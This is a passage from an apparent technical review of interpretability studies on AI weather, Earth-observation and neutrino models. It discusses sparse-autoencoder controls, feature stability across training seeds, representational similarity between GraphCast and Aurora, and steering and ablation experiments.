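Maps of the features show a difference that these percentages, which measure only precision, don't capture. The random dictionary's dry-savanna feature covers only the Sahel, missing southern Africa, South America and Australia, and its tropical feature misses the Congo basin. The trained features cover much more of their zones. They also vary within a patch, while the random ones are active on almost every pixel of their top patches. The trained dictionary's advantage appears to be in recall, which Benson and colleagues judged from the maps but didn't score.

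### Detecting unfamiliar pixels

Benson and colleagues also tested whether sparse codes can be used to warn users that a mapping model is unreliable in a new place. Mixed embedding dimensions can make the area of applicability misleading, so they measured the distance to the nearest training pixels using sparse codes instead of the embeddings.

They trained ridge regressions to predict canopy height or elevation from the embeddings. In each test they held out 1,000 sites and trained on 12,000 others, varying how far apart the two sets were, either in kilometres or in climate. They then computed the rank correlation between the held-out pixels' distances from the training data and the sizes of their prediction errors. A higher correlation means that distance gives a better warning of large errors.

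The table shows how often and by how much the sparse code improved on the ordinary embedding. The random code here uses random directions and an untrained encoder.

| Target and embedding | Trained SAE better | Median gain | Random code better | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy height, AlphaEarth | 77 of 88 tests | +0.17 | 75 of 88 tests | +0.19 |
| Canopy height, Tessera | 75 of 88 tests | +0.21 | 57 of 88 tests | +0.07 |
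| Elevation, AlphaEarth | 41 of 88 tests | 0.00 | – | – |
| Elevation, Tessera | 49 of 88 tests | +0.02 | – | – |

The sparse code helps with canopy height but not elevation. On AlphaEarth, the random code helps just as much, so the benefit can't come from learned concepts. On Tessera, the trained dictionary does much better than the random code, one of the clearer results in its favour. The 88 tests for each target are not independent, though, because they use only 16 sets of held-out sites.

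Benson and colleagues suggest that canopy height depends on the type of vegetation, and a few features can show whether a given type is present. Elevation varies within every type of land cover, so a new mountain range may not activate any unfamiliar feature. The same limitation would apply to temperature.

An earlier version of the test also showed an advantage for the SAE on elevation, but it disappeared when the researchers used both distances to rank the errors of the same regression. They had originally trained one regression on the embeddings and another on the sparse codes, and compared each distance with the errors of its own regression. The sparse distance ranked errors better in 70 of 104 cases, but the regression on sparse codes predicted elevation less accurately, and its larger errors were easier to rank.

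### A random GraphCast

To test whether the model itself learned anything, MacMillan and Ouellette ran the weather data through a GraphCast with random weights and trained a new SAE on its activations. A random dictionary can't test this because it is applied to the embeddings of a trained model.

They found the same daily and seasonal cycles, and also compared maps of the 20 most active features from each model. The trained GraphCast's features looked much more like atmospheric phenomena, while the random model's features were mostly active in fixed regions of the globe.

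This is evidence that training gave GraphCast a more weather-like representation, but it rests on visual inspection. The 20 most active features also may not be the ones that best match a physical quantity. MacMillan and Ouellette don't report how well the random model's features detect cyclones, so it is unclear how much of the trained feature's F1 of 0.48 depends on what GraphCast learned. A random network can pass on part of its input, and a cyclone already stands out in the pressure and wind data that GraphCast receives.

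### What each control can rule out

Young and Keshav used another kind of control, in which both the model and the dictionary are trained. They compared selected features with random sets of features, and the selected features dated more events correctly in all 14 of their disturbance tests. The difference was smallest for fires in Australia, where the selected features dated 62% of events correctly and the random sets dated 37%. For landslides, the figures were 100% and 37%.

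The random sets' scores depend partly on how strict the test is. For fires in the western United States, only the year after the fire counted as correct, and random sets typically scored 14%. Where two years counted as correct, they typically scored between 20% and 46%.

| Control | What is random | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary | The directions of the SAE | The score doesn't depend on learned directions |
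| Random model | The weights of the model | The score comes from the input data or the model's architecture |
| Random sets of features | The choice of features | The selected features are no better than others |

A trained dictionary may only tie with a random one even when the model represents a quantity well. AlphaEarth, for example, may represent water so distinctly that even random directions pick it up, and the score would then reflect something real about the embedding. A trained dictionary may also beat a random one on a model that has learned nothing, because its directions can still fit patterns that passed through from the input.

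The random sets in Young and Keshav's study show that the fire features carry more information about the timing of fires than arbitrary features do, but they don't rule out that a random dictionary would also contain fire features. It might well contain some, since burned land stands out in the raw Tessera embeddings, and the same selection procedure could be used to look for them.

None of these studies reports results for both a random dictionary and a random model on the same physical quantity. GraphCast's cyclone feature would be a good place to test both, because MacMillan and Ouellette already have labels and a way to score each feature. The results would be hard to predict from reconstruction accuracy alone. On OlmoEarth, with 192 active features, the random dictionary reconstructs the embeddings much less accurately than the trained one, yet 995 of the random dictionary's features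 match at least one concept group, compared with 609 of the trained dictionary's.

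## Whether retraining finds the same physical features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Researchers can retrain it on the same activations with a different seed and check whether the same features come back. A feature that doesn't come back can't be the network's own unit of representation, because the network hasn't changed. It is only part of one possible way to divide up the activations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls agreement between runs a prerequisite for finding a network's true features. Researchers can measure this agreement even though they have no list of the true features to compare with.

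Linear probes mostly avoid this problem. The loss of a ridge regression has a single minimum, so refitting the regression to the same data gives the same weights. An SAE's loss has many local minima, and the seed affects which one training reaches.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that many dictionaries can reconstruct the same data, and that theory guarantees a unique answer only under strong conditions. One condition is that the dictionary's directions are nearly perpendicular. If m features are active at once, the absolute cosine between any two directions must be below 1/(m − 1). With 32 active features, as in the GraphCast dictionaries, the limit is 1/31, or about 0.032. But any 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions include at least one pair with an absolute cosine of 0.041 or more. The guarantee therefore can't apply to these dictionaries, though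 retraining might still find the same features.

### Cyclones in 80 dictionaries

The GraphCast cyclone feature that MacMillan and Ouellette found came from a single training run. In their cyclone study, Liu and colleagues trained five SAEs with different seeds at each of GraphCast's 16 layers. They used three measures to compare the features of these 80 SAEs with 205 cyclones at 2,115 six-hourly time steps.

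The measure for position is F1, which compares the mesh nodes where a feature is active with those within the storms' 34-knot wind radii. Each feature's score is its median F1 over all time steps.

The measure for intensity is a difference,

D = a − p

where a is the feature's strongest activation inside the footprint and p is the depth of the lowest pressure there, relative to what is normal for the place and season. Liu and colleagues rescale both to run from 0 to 1 over all storm records. If a storm has a p of 0.6 and the feature an a of 0.8, D is 0.2, so the feature is too strong for that storm.

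For pressure structure, the score is the rank correlation between a feature's activation and the depth of the pressure anomaly at the nodes around a storm. A feature scores well if its activation is strongest where the pressure is lowest and weakens outwards.

At layer 8, the leading feature's median F1 ranges from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five runs. Its lead over the runner-up ranges from 0.027 to 0.308, so one run has two cyclone features that are almost equally good and another has one clear cyclone feature. In four runs, one feature may seem to cover both position and pressure. But in the run with seed 50112, feature 277 is best for position, and feature 3984 correlates more strongly with the pressure field.

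The leading feature also differs from run to run, although its changing number isn't evidence of this, because an SAE's features have no natural order. The same direction could be number 613 in one dictionary and 277 in another. The second-best cyclone feature in the reference run happens to have the same number, 1710, as MacMillan and Ouellette's Arctic sea-ice feature. Liu and colleagues didn't match features by direction, so the leading features of two runs may be similar even though their numbers differ. The differences in F1 are better evidence that the runs divided up the cyclone information differently.

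### The effective feature number

To describe how a match is spread over a dictionary, Liu and colleagues use the effective feature number. They divide each feature's score by the total to get its share p, then compute

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … )

N is 1 if a single feature has the whole score and 4 if four features have equal shares. In the reference run at layer 8, the four best features for position have median F1 scores of 0.512, 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154. These add up to 1.055, so the shares are 0.485, 0.192, 0.176 and 0.146. The squared shares add up to about 0.325, so N is 1/0.325, or about 3.1.

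Over the 3,589 features in that dictionary with usable scores on all three measures, the values are much larger:

| Measure | Effective feature number |
|---|---|
| Position | 18.5 |
| Pressure structure | 59.5 |
| Intensity | 703.1 |
| Overlap of position and pressure structure | 4.4 |

The overlap counts each feature at the smaller of its two shares. Its low value means that few features match both position and pressure structure. Liu and colleagues describe the organization as "distributed but partially bundled".

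These numbers may overstate how widely the information is spread. Suppose one feature has an F1 of 0.5 and 200 nearly useless ones each have an F1 of 0.01. The scores add up to 2.5 and their squares to 0.27, so N is 2.5²/0.27, or about 23. A dictionary with a single good cyclone feature can therefore have a higher effective number than the 18.5 reported for position.

The value for intensity, 703, is even harder to interpret. A feature earns a positive score if its typical error is below about 0.25, the error of a feature that is never active. A feature with a constant rescaled strength of 0.25 across storms would probably pass, although it can't tell a weak storm from a strong one. So 703 doesn't mean that hundreds of features track intensity.

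The dictionary-wide values also come only from the reference run, which has the strongest leading feature of the five. For the other runs, Liu and colleagues give effective numbers within the top four features. At layer 8, these range from 3.08 to 3.94 for position and from 1.16 to 2.88 for pressure structure. These values can only lie between 1 and 4, so the similarity between runs isn't very surprising.

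### How often features come back in language models

Most of the evidence on random seeds comes from language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired features from two runs to maximize the similarity of their directions, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mainly varied dictionary size but also compared dictionaries of equal size. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability visible in a single run.

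All four studies use a cosine threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46°. This is far above chance in 512 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.04.

| Study | Network | Features in dictionary | Share of features that came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% in a second run |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% in a second run |
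| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | Various | 94% in another dictionary of the same size |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of the other runs |
| Lim and colleagues, 64 active | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 64% in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues, 256 active | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 3% in both other runs |

The sparsity rule explains part of the spread. Leask and colleagues penalized the size of the activations, while the other rows are for TopK dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two rules with about the same number of active features. They counted a feature as unstable if it came back in at most 5% of the other runs, and found that 0.3% of features were unstable with a penalty and 9.8% with TopK. But the TopK dictionary reconstructed the activations better, explaining 89% of their variance against 83% with the penalty. *Position* (2025), which argues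 that researchers should prioritize consistency, reports that careful choices of architecture and training can make features highly consistent.

When TopK dictionaries are retrained, fewer features reappear if more are active at once. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between runs with larger dictionaries and more with longer training. GraphCast's dictionaries are fairly small and have only 32 features active at once, so most of their features may reappear. Cyclone features could be an exception because unstable features tend to be rarely active. In GPT-2, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. A perfect cyclone feature would be active on only about 0.01% of GraphCast's mesh nodes.

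Lim and colleagues found that features whose directions have close neighbours in their own dictionary reappear more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Having close neighbours predicts stability better than rarity does. Using this and five other statistics from one run, they could distinguish stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.87. The predictor transferred well to larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance (0.41) until they rescaled the statistics to fit that model, which raised the score to 0.77. Anyone applying it to GraphCast would therefore have to check it there, which Liu and colleagues' repeated runs would make possible.

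A feature can recur in every run without being fundamental. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that each object needs one active feature instead of two. Every run might find the same nine features because the sparsity rule favours them, even though the network represents colour and shape separately. A feature for Atlantic hurricanes could arise in the same way, by combining a type of storm with a place.

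### The same space with different axes

When a feature doesn't come back, the information it carried may still be in the new dictionary. Consider three directions along the axes of a three-dimensional space: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A second run might find these instead:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

The new directions are also perpendicular to one another and have length 1. The highest cosine between any new direction and any old one is 2/3, just below the usual threshold of 0.7, so none of the features count as recovered. Yet both sets span the same subspace, so they can produce the same vectors if activations can be negative as well as positive.

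Gerasimov and colleagues think this explains much of the instability in GPT-2. They found the main directions along which the unstable features of one run vary, and these directions also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. In a test with artificial data, they built 100 known features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. They recovered the 20 in the plane only about a quarter of the time, although they did recover much of the plane itself.

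The shared subspace in the GPT-2 result is large, which makes the result less striking. The unstable features effectively occupy about 60% of the dimensions, or roughly 460 of 768. Even a random subspace of that size captures, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length, so some agreement between runs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that some unstable features may not arise in this way.

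A similar test on GraphCast would be much stricter. Researchers could take the directions of the four best cyclone features in one run and measure what share of another run's leading direction lies in the subspace they span. For a random direction in 512 dimensions, that share would be 4/512, or less than 1%. A high share would show that the runs had found the same cyclone information but divided it among features differently. Liu and colleagues have published their dictionaries, so the test would take little computing.

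### What the recurring pattern establishes

In all five runs at layer 8, several features match the position of cyclones to some degree, and fewer of them also match the pressure field, so this pattern isn't a quirk of one seed. But the number of good candidates and how well they work vary between runs, so it would be misleading to speak of "the" cyclone feature in GraphCast.

But the pattern may not describe how GraphCast organizes information about cyclones. Liu and colleagues name three possible sources: how the properties of a real storm vary together, how GraphCast encodes them, and how the SAE divides up the activations. The first could explain much of the overlap, because the pressure in a cyclone is lowest near the centre, so any feature that is strongest there will match both the position and the pressure field.

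The third possibility is also hard to exclude, because all the dictionaries have the same size and sparsity rule. Five runs with the same settings can share the same bias, as in the example of the blue square. Varying the settings would help, as would running the same measures on a random dictionary or on a GraphCast with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the random-weights control on GPT-2. Few SAE features came back from run to run, although automatic descriptions of the features still scored well, so stability distinguished the trained network from the random one better than the descriptions did.

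### Six hours ahead

Liu and colleagues got a more informative result when they compared the activation of each dictionary's leading position feature with the storm's present state and with its state six hours later, the time GraphCast is forecasting.

Up to layer 7, the feature matches the present position at least as well as the later one. It matches the later position better from layer 8 on, and the later pressure field better from layer 9 on. The intensity measure shows no clear shift. These results are medians over the five runs, so they don't depend on finding the same feature each time.

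The result is more convincing because the features were chosen for their match with the present storm, which should favour the present. However, the shift is small, since a storm moving at 20 km/h covers 120 km in six hours, about the spacing of GraphCast's mesh nodes. Checking westward-moving and eastward-moving storms separately would help, because a feature that always sat slightly west of a storm would also seem to predict the path of storms moving west.

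Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, found a similar development without using an SAE. They turned the activations of each layer into a weather map with the model's own decoder, the part that normally produces the forecast. Because the decoder expects activations in the form they have at the last layer, they first fitted a translator for each earlier layer:

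x_final ≈ W x + b

In GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, the maps got closer to the correct forecast with nearly every layer. All three models adjusted large weather patterns first and finer details later.

Part of this skill may come from the translators. For most variables, the maps decoded before GraphCast's first processing layer had only about 30% to 70% of the error of a forecast that repeats the current weather. Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder and decoder do much of the forecasting. But they fitted each translator to predict the final activations from earlier ones, so it can learn to do some of the forecasting itself, just as a probe can compute a quantity that the network hasn't computed yet.

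### Similarity between GraphCast and Aurora

Comparing different models is a broader version of the same test. If two weather models with different designs represent the atmosphere in similar ways, the representation is less likely to be an accident of either one. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) argue that models with different designs do represent the atmosphere similarly.

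Slides with the same title by Craig and colleagues contain preliminary results for GraphCast and Aurora. The researchers can't compare the two models' activations directly, because the numbers have different meanings and there are different numbers of them. Instead, they check whether two weather situations that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. For each pair of situations i and j, they compute the products

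xᵢ·xⱼ in GraphCast and yᵢ·yⱼ in Aurora

and measure how well the two sets of products agree. This is called centred kernel alignment. Most pairs of vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and say little about similarity, so the researchers use a variant, CKNNA, that considers only close neighbours. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines it, a pair counts only if each situation is among the other's nearest neighbours in both models.

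Using ten neighbours and data from January 2020, Craig and colleagues obtained these values at the last processing layer:

| Comparison | CKNNA |
|---|---|
| Different versions of GraphCast | about 0.95 |
| GraphCast and Aurora, tropical location | about 0.8 |
| GraphCast and Aurora, mid-latitude location in winter | about 0.5 |

For comparison, reported values range from 0.06 to 0.22 between language and vision models and from 0.03 to 0.55 between models of molecules, with up to 0.85 for similar designs.

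The weather models would be expected to score higher because both learned from ERA5 and their last layers lead to nearly the same forecast. Two models could therefore reach a high score by preserving similarities already present in the weather data. Researchers could measure this effect by computing CKNNA between each model's representations and the raw weather fields.

The timing of the samples may also raise the scores. Each comparison covers a single location in a single month, and the weather at noon usually resembles the weather at six in the evening. If many of a situation's ten nearest neighbours are the time steps just before and after it, any two reasonable weather models will largely agree on them. In the tropics, where the weather changes little from day to day, the time of day could have a similar effect. Excluding neighbours from the same few days would remove much of this inflation,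 but would require more than one month of data.

Even a high score after these controls wouldn't mean that GraphCast and Aurora share individual features. CKNNA depends only on dot products between whole activation vectors, so rotating all of one model's activations together doesn't change it. As in the example with three axes, two models can represent the same storms as similar without sharing any direction.

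## Whether the model uses the physical variables that are found in it

Suppose the last layer of a network holds two numbers, a and b, and the network's output is 3a. If b equals the soil moisture, a linear probe can read soil moisture from this layer perfectly. But changing b has no effect on the output, so the network doesn't use soil moisture in this layer. A real network can also carry unused information, perhaps because it passed through from the input or because an earlier stage of training required it.

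A probe can't show whether a network uses a variable because it only observes the activations. To find out, researchers have to change the activations during a run and see what happens to the output. They call this steering when they push the output in a chosen direction, and ablation when they remove a feature. Weather models suit these experiments because they output physical fields, so researchers can check whether a storm gets stronger and whether the altered storm still obeys the laws of physics.

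### Turning a cyclone feature up and down

MacMillan and Ouellette steered GraphCast with feature 3243, the SAE feature that they had matched to tropical cyclones. At each forecast step they ran the model as usual up to layer 8, where every mesh node has a vector x of 512 numbers. They split this vector into two parts:

x = x̂ + (x − x̂)

The first part is the SAE's reconstruction, and the second is the error, which is what the SAE fails to capture. They multiplied the activation of feature 3243 by 1 + γ, recomputed the reconstruction, and added the original error back. Adding the error back prevents the SAE's imperfect reconstruction from changing the forecast, so the model runs exactly as normal when γ is zero.

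All this amounts to a small addition. If z is the feature's activation at a node and d is its direction, the new vector is

x_new = x + γ z d

The edit therefore changes nothing where the feature is inactive, which is nearly everywhere outside cyclones. It can strengthen or weaken an existing storm, but it can't create one over a calm ocean.

The remaining layers then ran normally. Each forecast became the input for the next step, where the researchers repeated the edit. They started at noon UTC on 28 August 2021, as Hurricane Ida began to intensify rapidly, and ran the model for 40 steps, or ten days. They tried seven values of γ, from −0.5 to 0.5.

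The storm's strength changed steadily with γ. Positive values produced stronger winds and a lower central pressure, and negative values had the opposite effect. At the largest value, 0.5, the storm intensified out of control and became unphysical. At all other values, it kept roughly to its usual path and weakened after reaching land. The other cyclones that MacMillan and Ouellette tested responded similarly.

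The runaway storm is less surprising given that the boost is repeated at each of the 40 steps in the ten-day forecast. If every increase carried over fully to the next step, a 5% boost would multiply the feature by 1.05⁴⁰, or about 7, and a 50% boost would multiply it by about 11 million. The real feedback must be weaker, because GraphCast computes the activation again from the weather at every step.

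The experiment is evidence that GraphCast uses the feature, because changing a feature it did not use could not have changed the storms. It is weaker evidence of what the feature represents. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that an apparent hurricane feature might only mark places at certain latitudes where the air rotates strongly. Raising such a feature could also strengthen storms.

### Whether the altered storms obey physics

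To see how complete GraphCast's internal picture of a cyclone is, MacMillan and Ouellette checked the altered forecasts against three physical relationships. Hydrostatic balance means that pressure falls with height just fast enough to support the weight of the air above:

∂p/∂z = −ρg

where p is pressure, z is now height, ρ is the density of the air and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Between two pressure levels, this ties the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature:

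T = g ΔZ / [R ln(p₁/p₂)]

Here T is the layer's average temperature (adjusted for moisture), ΔZ is its thickness, p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at its bottom and top, and R is the gas constant for dry air (287 in standard units). If the layer between 600 and 500 hPa is 1,413 m thick, its temperature should be about 265 K. A forecast of 267 K for that layer would be out of balance by 2 K. ERA5 can also be out of balance by about 0.1 K, because adding observations to the physics model disturbs the balance.

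Mass continuity means that air doesn't appear or vanish. In pressure coordinates it takes the form

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y + ∂ω/∂p = 0

where x and y are now distances to the east and north, u and v are the winds in those directions, and ω is the vertical motion, measured as the rate at which a parcel's pressure changes. If air flows together near the surface, for example, it has to rise. Both relationships largely held in the altered forecasts for Ida, judging by their root-mean-square errors.

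Gradient wind balance is more specific to cyclones. Around the eye, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly offsets the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f v

where Z is the height of a pressure level, r is the distance from the eye, v is now the wind speed around it, and f depends on the latitude. At 27° north, f is about 0.000066 per second. With a wind of 40 m/s at 50 km from the eye, the right-hand side is 0.0346 m/s², so the pressure level has to slope by 3.5 m per kilometre. With a wind of 50 m/s, it has to slope by 5.4 m per kilometre.

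In this example, a 25% stronger wind requires a 54% steeper slope, so an edit that raised both by the same percentage would break the balance. MacMillan and Ouellette calculated the wind from the altered pressure field and compared it with the wind in the same forecast. The two agreed closely for intermediate values of γ.

### Balance as a sign of self-repair

MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether these checks test the model's concept of a cyclone or its ability to correct disturbances. Eight layers and the decoder come after the edit, all trained to produce realistic weather. They might turn many kinds of disturbance into balanced fields, and they can do so again at each forecast step.

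Some AI weather models restore balance on their own. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) started Pangu-Weather, another AI forecasting model, from an unbalanced state of the atmosphere, and the flow adjusted realistically towards balance within hours. That experiment changed the model's input rather than its activations, but GraphCast's altered forecasts also become its inputs at every step after the first.

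The balance checks are therefore better evidence that the altered forecasts are realistic than that feature 3243 represents a cyclone. A useful control, which MacMillan and Ouellette do not report, would be to add random vectors of the same size at the same nodes. If these did not change the storm's strength but the fields were still balanced, the change in strength seen with feature 3243 would be due to the feature, and the balance would be due to self-repair.

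The small size of their edits does count in their favour. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) successfully steered two language models with vectors 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in activation. At natural size, the same vectors had little effect. Steering with such long vectors can change the output without recreating a state that the model normally uses. A 5% change to the cyclone feature is probably well within its range in real storms, at least in the first few steps.

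### Control features and random directions

Gu and Last ran more controls, using the same dictionary and seven rapidly intensifying storms. They steered with two other features, which they had labelled by their association with ERA5 variables. Feature 2401 is linked to convection, the rise of warm, moist air, and feature 3316 to rotation near the surface. Within 1,500 km of each storm's starting position, they changed the activation z to

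z_new = z + (α − 1) max(z − z₀, 0)

where z₀ is the feature's typical activation at the same place and time of year when there is no storm. Setting α to 0 removes the storm's excess activation, and values above 1 amplify it.

Removing the excess made the forecast storms weaker. The fall in central pressure as they intensified was smaller by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the rotation feature. As a control, Gu and Last applied the same formula to three features that are active about as often around the world but have no link to the storms. The median effect was less than 0.1 hPa.

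This control is weaker than it looks because the control features are only about 2% as active inside the storm as the convection features, so the formula removes almost nothing. Even if every direction affected the storm equally, an edit 2% as large would change the pressure by only about 0.05 hPa.

Random directions of equal size avoid this problem. Gu and Last tested five, but compared them only with a group of three convection features. They give no figures for the effect on the storms, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on the particular direction.

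Amplifying the features can also improve forecasts, because GraphCast usually underestimates rapid intensification. With the best α for each storm, the median reduction in pressure error was 51% for convection and 42% for rotation. But a forecaster would have to choose α in advance. At α = 3, the convection feature cut the error for Hurricane Michael from 6.4 to 1.6 hPa but raised it for Typhoon Haiyan from 1.8 to 9.6. For a more realistic test, Gu and Last chose each storm's α from the results for the other six:

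| Forecast | Median pressure error (hPa) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.4 |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 |
| Rotation feature amplified | 2.5 |
| Statistical correction | 2.3 |

The statistical correction adds the average error of the other six storms to the forecast pressure and leaves the network unchanged. It does slightly better than the rotation feature. A better forecast is therefore weak evidence that a feature has the right label, because almost anything that deepens the storms will help a model that makes them too shallow. The errors are also measured against ERA5, whose lowest pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements.

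A model can also depend heavily on a feature without physical meaning. When Gu and Last removed one of GraphCast's grid-locked features, the error in the height of the 500 hPa level after two days rose by 1.50 m, or 19%, averaged over six starting dates. Removing a feature of similar coverage that is fixed to land had almost no effect. Many other mesh features mattered less, but a catalogue limited to physical features would have left this one out.

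### Heatwaves, vortices and cyclone winds

Cheon steered the weather model SONNY by adding α times the direction of the heatwave feature to its activations, then ran a 24-hour forecast for each of five days in the June 2019 heatwave. At α = 2, the average temperature over Europe rose by 1.42 K, and parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula warmed by more than 3 K. Areas outside western Europe hardly changed.

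The warming was almost exactly proportional to α, which Cheon takes as a sign that the feature encodes a continuous scale of heatwave intensity. But any sufficiently small change to a smooth function has a nearly proportional effect:

f(x + αd) ≈ f(x) + α × (rate of change of f along d)

Editing along a random direction would also give a straight line, although not necessarily warming over Europe, and Cheon reports no test of random directions. The edit comes at the last full-width block, where little processing remains. It therefore shows that the output stage converts this direction into higher temperatures, but not that SONNY uses the feature to predict how a heatwave develops.

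Surface pressure fell as the temperature rose. Cheon attributes this to air rising over hot ground, which is plausible, but the blocking high would have explained a rise in pressure equally well. A formal balance check like those for Hurricane Ida would be more informative. Cheon also says in the abstract that steering confirmed the typhoon feature, but presents steering results only for the heatwave.

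In *Physics Steering*, Fear and colleagues (2025) used concept vectors instead of SAE features to steer Walrus, the fluid simulation model in which Rosenfeld and Sonnewald had looked for enstrophy. They ran the model on simulations from two physical regimes, took the difference between the activations, and added it to the activations during other forecasts. This could induce or remove a physical feature of the flow, and it also worked across different kinds of physics, which makes it less likely that the vector only encodes peculiarities of the simulations it came from. But the difference between two regimes includes everything that distinguishes them, so the result doesn't isolate a single quantity such as enstrophy.

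Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding the Forecast*, steered Aurora to correct its cyclone winds, which are consistently too weak. They say this bias comes from the reanalysis data, so ordinary retraining often fails to remove it. They shifted internal features associated with wind speed and compared the forecasts with an archive of observed cyclones, a stricter reference than ERA5. They report significantly smaller wind errors and equally accurate storm tracks. Their conference abstract contains no figures and mentions no control directions. As with GraphCast's pressure errors, a simple correction to the wind speeds might reduce the errors as much.

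Researchers can also test what a model uses by changing its input, as Kasteleyn and Lucic did when they masked pixels for the Great Storm of 1987. Their analysis also linked the surface winds to conditions near the 150 hPa level, far above the ground. Such tests can show which parts of the input a forecast depends on, but not which internal variables carry the information.

### A neutrino detector with two heads

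The sharpest contrast between a model containing a physical variable and using it comes from particle physics. The IceCube detector uses light sensors in the Antarctic ice to record faint flashes caused by neutrinos. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies PolarBERT, a transformer that condenses the light pulses from each event into 256 numbers. A small network attached to PolarBERT, the direction head, estimates the neutrino's direction from these numbers alone.

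The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features on simulated events, with an average of 16 active per event. One feature responds to events that are bright and clean, meaning that little of the light comes from pulses likely to be noise. On new data, it separated these events from dim, noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.91. The AUROC fell to 0.79, still well above chance, when the researchers compared events with similar numbers of pulses, total charge (a measure of the light recorded) and direction. They found a similar feature in all four SAEs trained from different seeds, and it passed every control in three of them.

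They then removed features and measured the effect on the direction head. They also trained a second head on the same 256 numbers, leaving the rest of PolarBERT unchanged. This uncertainty head predicts how far off the estimated direction will be, in the form

l = ln(1 + error in degrees)

| Features removed | Change in the direction head's error | Change in l from the uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|
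| Bright, clean events | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| 194 features that weaken as events get noisier | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 features that strengthen as events get noisier | −0.01° | −0.085 |

Removing the feature barely changed the direction head's output. For comparison, removing unrelated features that were active about as often changed the head's error by 0.02°, while replacing all 256 numbers with their averages changed the predicted direction by 56°. Copying the feature's values from clean events into noisy ones also had no clear effect.

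The uncertainty head uses the feature. A rise of 0.31 in l multiplies 1 + error by e^0.31 (about 1.36), so a predicted error of 10° becomes about 14°. This makes sense because an event that no longer looks bright and clean should be harder to reconstruct. The rise was between 0.19 and 0.61 across the four SAEs, far more than for control features.

One head therefore barely uses a feature that matters to the other, so researchers who say that a model "uses" a variable have to specify for which output.

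PolarBERT retains this unused information about brightness at least partly because of its earlier training. Before the researchers adapted the model to predict directions, it had learned to predict an event's total charge from these same 256 numbers. A linear probe recovers the charge with an R² of 0.997 before that adaptation and 0.960 after it.

These tests cover only the last step, from the 256 numbers to the answer. PolarBERT's earlier layers may use information about noise to work out the direction, for example by giving unreliable pulses less weight, and the direction head may then no longer need that information. The study therefore doesn't establish that PolarBERT as a whole ignores the quality of an event.

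The unused information helped identify events with smaller errors. Across all events, the median error in direction was 51.3°. Keeping the 20% with the highest total charge reduced it to 20.2°, and keeping the 20% that the uncertainty head rated best reduced it to 3.2°. A simple linear regression on the 256 numbers did equally well, so this gain didn't require an SAE, but the SAE identified some of the physical information behind the predictions.

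### When removing a feature misleads

A large effect can also be misleading, as with another PolarBERT feature. Its average activation rises with the total charge, but its activation on a single event is a poor guide to whether that event is bright or dim. Setting the feature to zero increased the direction head's error by 15.0° for bright, clean events and by 10.9° for dim, clean ones. Someone who only removed the feature might conclude that the direction head relies on brightness.

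But Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found that raising the activation also increased the error, which was smallest at the natural value in all four SAEs. They conclude that the feature helps keep the 256 numbers in a workable state, and that the direction head doesn't use it as a measure of brightness. This makes the steady trend in the hurricane experiment more convincing than removal alone would have been, because changing the feature in one direction strengthened the storm and changing it in the other weakened it.

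The researchers also worked backward from the output. They calculated how the predicted direction responds to small changes in each of the 256 numbers, then combined the results over thousands of events. A single axis accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity. It was nearly perpendicular to every validated physical feature, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.15, so a search that began with physical labels would have missed it. For the typical event, however, this axis explained almost none of the sensitivity, so it isn't a universal mechanism.

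### Using the model's own decoder

Steering usually begins with a feature researchers have already chosen. Beylich and colleagues avoid choosing one by decoding each layer of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather into a weather map. They fit the translators used for decoding to each model's final activations, so the method needs no physical labels.

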